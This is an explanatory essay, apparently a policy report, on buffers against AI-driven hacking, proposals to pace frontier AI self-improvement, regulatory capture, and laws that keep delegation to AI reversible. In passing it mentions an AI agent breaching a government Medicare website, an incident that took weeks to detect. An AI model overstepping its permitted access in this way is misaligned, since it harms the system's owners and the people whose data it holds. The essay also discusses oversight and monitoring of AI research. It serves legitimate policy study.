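Anthropic created a buffer of this kind in April 2026, when it restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that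 sent some requests to a weaker model.

For defenders, the more important date is when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. Counting from April 2026, such a model would appear between July 2026 and April 2027. The *Consensus*, published in July, reports that scientists broadly expect abilities like those of Mythos to spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months.

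The slowest defenders have very little time to respond. According to the *Consensus*, new models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Somebody has to write, test and install a repair for each one. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used program, published a repair for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax failed to install it, and about two months later attackers broke in and took the personal data of some 147 million people.

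Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts like Glasswing "important but insufficient". They want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which lack the experts that large technology companies have. They say governments have done so little because resilience requires legislators, several agencies and many local bodies to act together for years. An order restricting an AI company needs only one decision by the executive, so it is easier to adopt even if it achieves less.

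### A buffer without an attacker

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that societies have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than people, so she is less confident that adaptation would work for such machines. Her argument also doesn't cover voluntary delegation, because there is no attacker and the organisation that would have to prepare is the one that wants to use the system.

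This makes the problem easier in one respect, because a benefits agency can choose when to hand its decisions to AI, whereas a hospital can't choose when criminals will get a better hacking tool. The agency could make the buffer as long as it liked. For example, it could run the system beside its caseworkers for two years, compare the results and change its mind.

The agency, however, has little reason to want a buffer. An organisation prepares for an attack to protect itself from a loss it fears, but preparing for delegation means paying for both the software and the caseworkers to avoid a loss that may appear only years later and fall mostly on claimants. A firm with competitors would also lose business while it waited. Unless a law requires the wait, a buffer therefore suits hazards that arrive too fast better than it suits a slow loss of the capacity to adapt.

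### Slowing the frontier

Some people would rather slow AI development itself. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter sought the ability to slow development, which would help only if someone later decided to use it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. That year's models were too weak to show what could go wrong with a powerful agent, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger, and would also give the public time to deliberate about how to use AI.

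Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation in November with five elements, including compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluators working inside companies. Another element is a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes stopping development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

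The effect would probably be modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, the median delay would be about two months for AI that can fully automate AI research and about three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, with wide uncertainty. The delays are probably short partly because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

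Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says could grow over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

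A longer wait could leave more time for correction, especially for detection, because evaluators could test the model before it had influenced its successors. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect its agent's breach of the Medicare website, and Australian staff confirmed the flaw on day 88. A 60-day wait would barely have covered detection, and a 90-day wait would just have covered confirmation too. Understanding what went wrong can take longer, as it did after the Flash Crash, when regulators needed almost five months.

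Governments couldn't decide within the 90-day wait unless a body already had the power to block a model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its oversight rules for benefit systems are due to start in December 2027. Acting during the wait would be easier than acting after it, because the company would have one faulty model to repair and no successors that the model had helped build.

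The wait would also leave most delegation unaffected. It restricts how an AI company uses its model in research, so an insurer could use the same model to settle claims from the day of its release. Delaying AI that can do nearly all office work by five months would hardly matter to a country that takes ten years to adapt. The strongest reason for the speed limit is that it might keep people involved in AI development, and Narayanan and his critics largely agree on this. He considers the fully autonomous cycle a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

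### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that only the largest firms can afford. Sacks had told CBS News in September that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rather see companies slow down voluntarily and face lawsuits over faulty products than have to seek a regulator's approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

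Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of AI companies' role in it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to deny that regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and resident evaluators would cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. The waiting period would mainly burden the company with the strongest model while its rivals caught up, so it would be poorly suited to protecting a lead. The agency running it could still favour some companies. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, raises this worry about government review of model releases. Under vague standards, companies might benefit as much from good relations with officials as from safety. A published test for what counts as "much more capable"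 and a right to challenge the agency in court would reduce that risk.

Lawsuits are a reasonable alternative for harms that someone can trace to a product. The EU's stricter liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026. Rules like these could give the two insurers a reason to keep human review. But nobody can sue over a profession's loss of skill, because no single product causes it. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants liability as well as regulation. He would also let US states go further than federal law. A company that mainly wanted protection from stricter rules would be unlikely to ask for either.

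### Making delegation easier to reverse

Governments and organisations can also address delegation directly, whatever AI companies do. Several existing laws and practices are examples of this, although most predate AI agents.

A legislature can reserve some decisions for people. Since January 2025, health insurers in California can't leave it to software to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make that decision. Insurers have to pay for that professional's time, so they may try to use as little of it as possible. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A law that reserves decisions for people also needs some check on how they make them, such as a minimum review time or a sample that outside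 doctors review.

Germany's law on administrative procedure allows a federal agency to fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Parliament therefore sets the boundary, whereas in New Zealand the ministry decides which decisions are simple enough to automate. The German rule has a hidden drawback, because legislators who want cheap automation can write rigid rules that leave officials no discretion.

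Authority to automate can also expire. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, France allowed software to scan video from public places for eight kinds of event, including abandoned bags and surges in a crowd. The permission lasted until 31 March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software worked much better for some kinds of event than for others. Parliament voted to extend the trial, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension on procedural grounds, and the government had to propose it again. An expiry date puts the burden of argument on those who want to continue, but it also requires an evaluation every few years, and equipment may have to stand idle.

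Expiry dates on software's authority are of little use without staff who can take over its work. France could let the authority lapse because police officers still watched ordinary screens. A benefits agency that had dismissed its caseworkers would have to renew its software's authority every time, whatever the evaluation found.

The nuclear industry has a demanding standard for keeping such staff in practice. An operator at an American reactor must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. Plants commonly employ an extra crew so that one can always be in training, which adds roughly a fifth to the number of operators. Few benefits agencies would pay for that many extra staff, but they may not need that many.

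Suppose an agency needs 1,000 caseworkers to run without AI, and each experienced caseworker can train three newcomers in three months, so its staff can quadruple in that time. An agency that had kept 100 caseworkers could reach 1,000 in about five months, and one that had kept 10 would need about ten months. An agency that had kept none would have nobody to train the newcomers. These figures are invented and rather optimistic, since trainers would have less time for claims, but they suggest that a small group in full practice is far more valuable than its share of the workload implies.

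Appeal rights let people ask a human to review a decision that affects them. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), the health research organisation KFF found that private insurers covering older Americans refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. People appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, but 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Not all the refusals involved software, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. Even so, a right that depends on sick people filling in forms will leave many errors uncorrected.

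Each appeal also takes staff time and normally corrects only one case. A legislature could require an agency that loses an appeal to check every other case with the same fault. Under that rule, the department running Robodebt could not have dropped one debt at a time while it kept sending letters. The first check might be very expensive, but mainly where the fault was widespread.

The best model for incident reporting comes from aviation. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. The public pays for analysts to read the reports, and some careless people escape punishment.

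Hospitals that use AI have much less to work with. The US health research agency AHRQ lists basic steps, such as deciding what counts as an AI-related safety event and giving frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. To track the gradual erosion of human agency, the definition of an incident should also include any outage in which staff tried and failed to take over from an AI system, even if no patient or claimant was harmed.

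These measures all cost money in ordinary years and help mainly in bad ones. Public bodies are the natural place to start because they could adopt the measures without losing customers.

### What researchers still need to measure

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* made societal resilience one of its four main areas of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It calls for better ways to monitor groups of agents after release, trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it, repair software faster and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for methods to verify the AI systems that developers increasingly depend on to supervise other AI systems. The paper adds that better methods won't be sufficient, because existing ones could have prevented many recent incidents if companies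 had had stronger reasons to use them.

Another priority is to measure how far AI companies have automated their own research, and to give outside authorities a secure way to learn when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold. Without these, a government could not tell whether a company was obeying a 90-day wait, or how close its research cycle was to running without people.

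Such a measure is hard to design. Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its work AI does at several levels of automation, with the highest level still at 0%. Narayanan warns against reading too much into the lower levels, because a company could automate every task it can specify and still depend on people to choose the tasks and connect the results. A more useful measure might count the points in the development of each new model where a person understands what is happening and could change it. If that number fell while the company still described its research as supervised, regulators would have reason to investigate.

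The *Consensus*'s priorities for policymakers include no similar measure for the institutions that use AI. Yet a benefits agency would be much easier to measure than an AI laboratory. If the agency held yearly exercises without AI, it could publish how many claims its staff decided.
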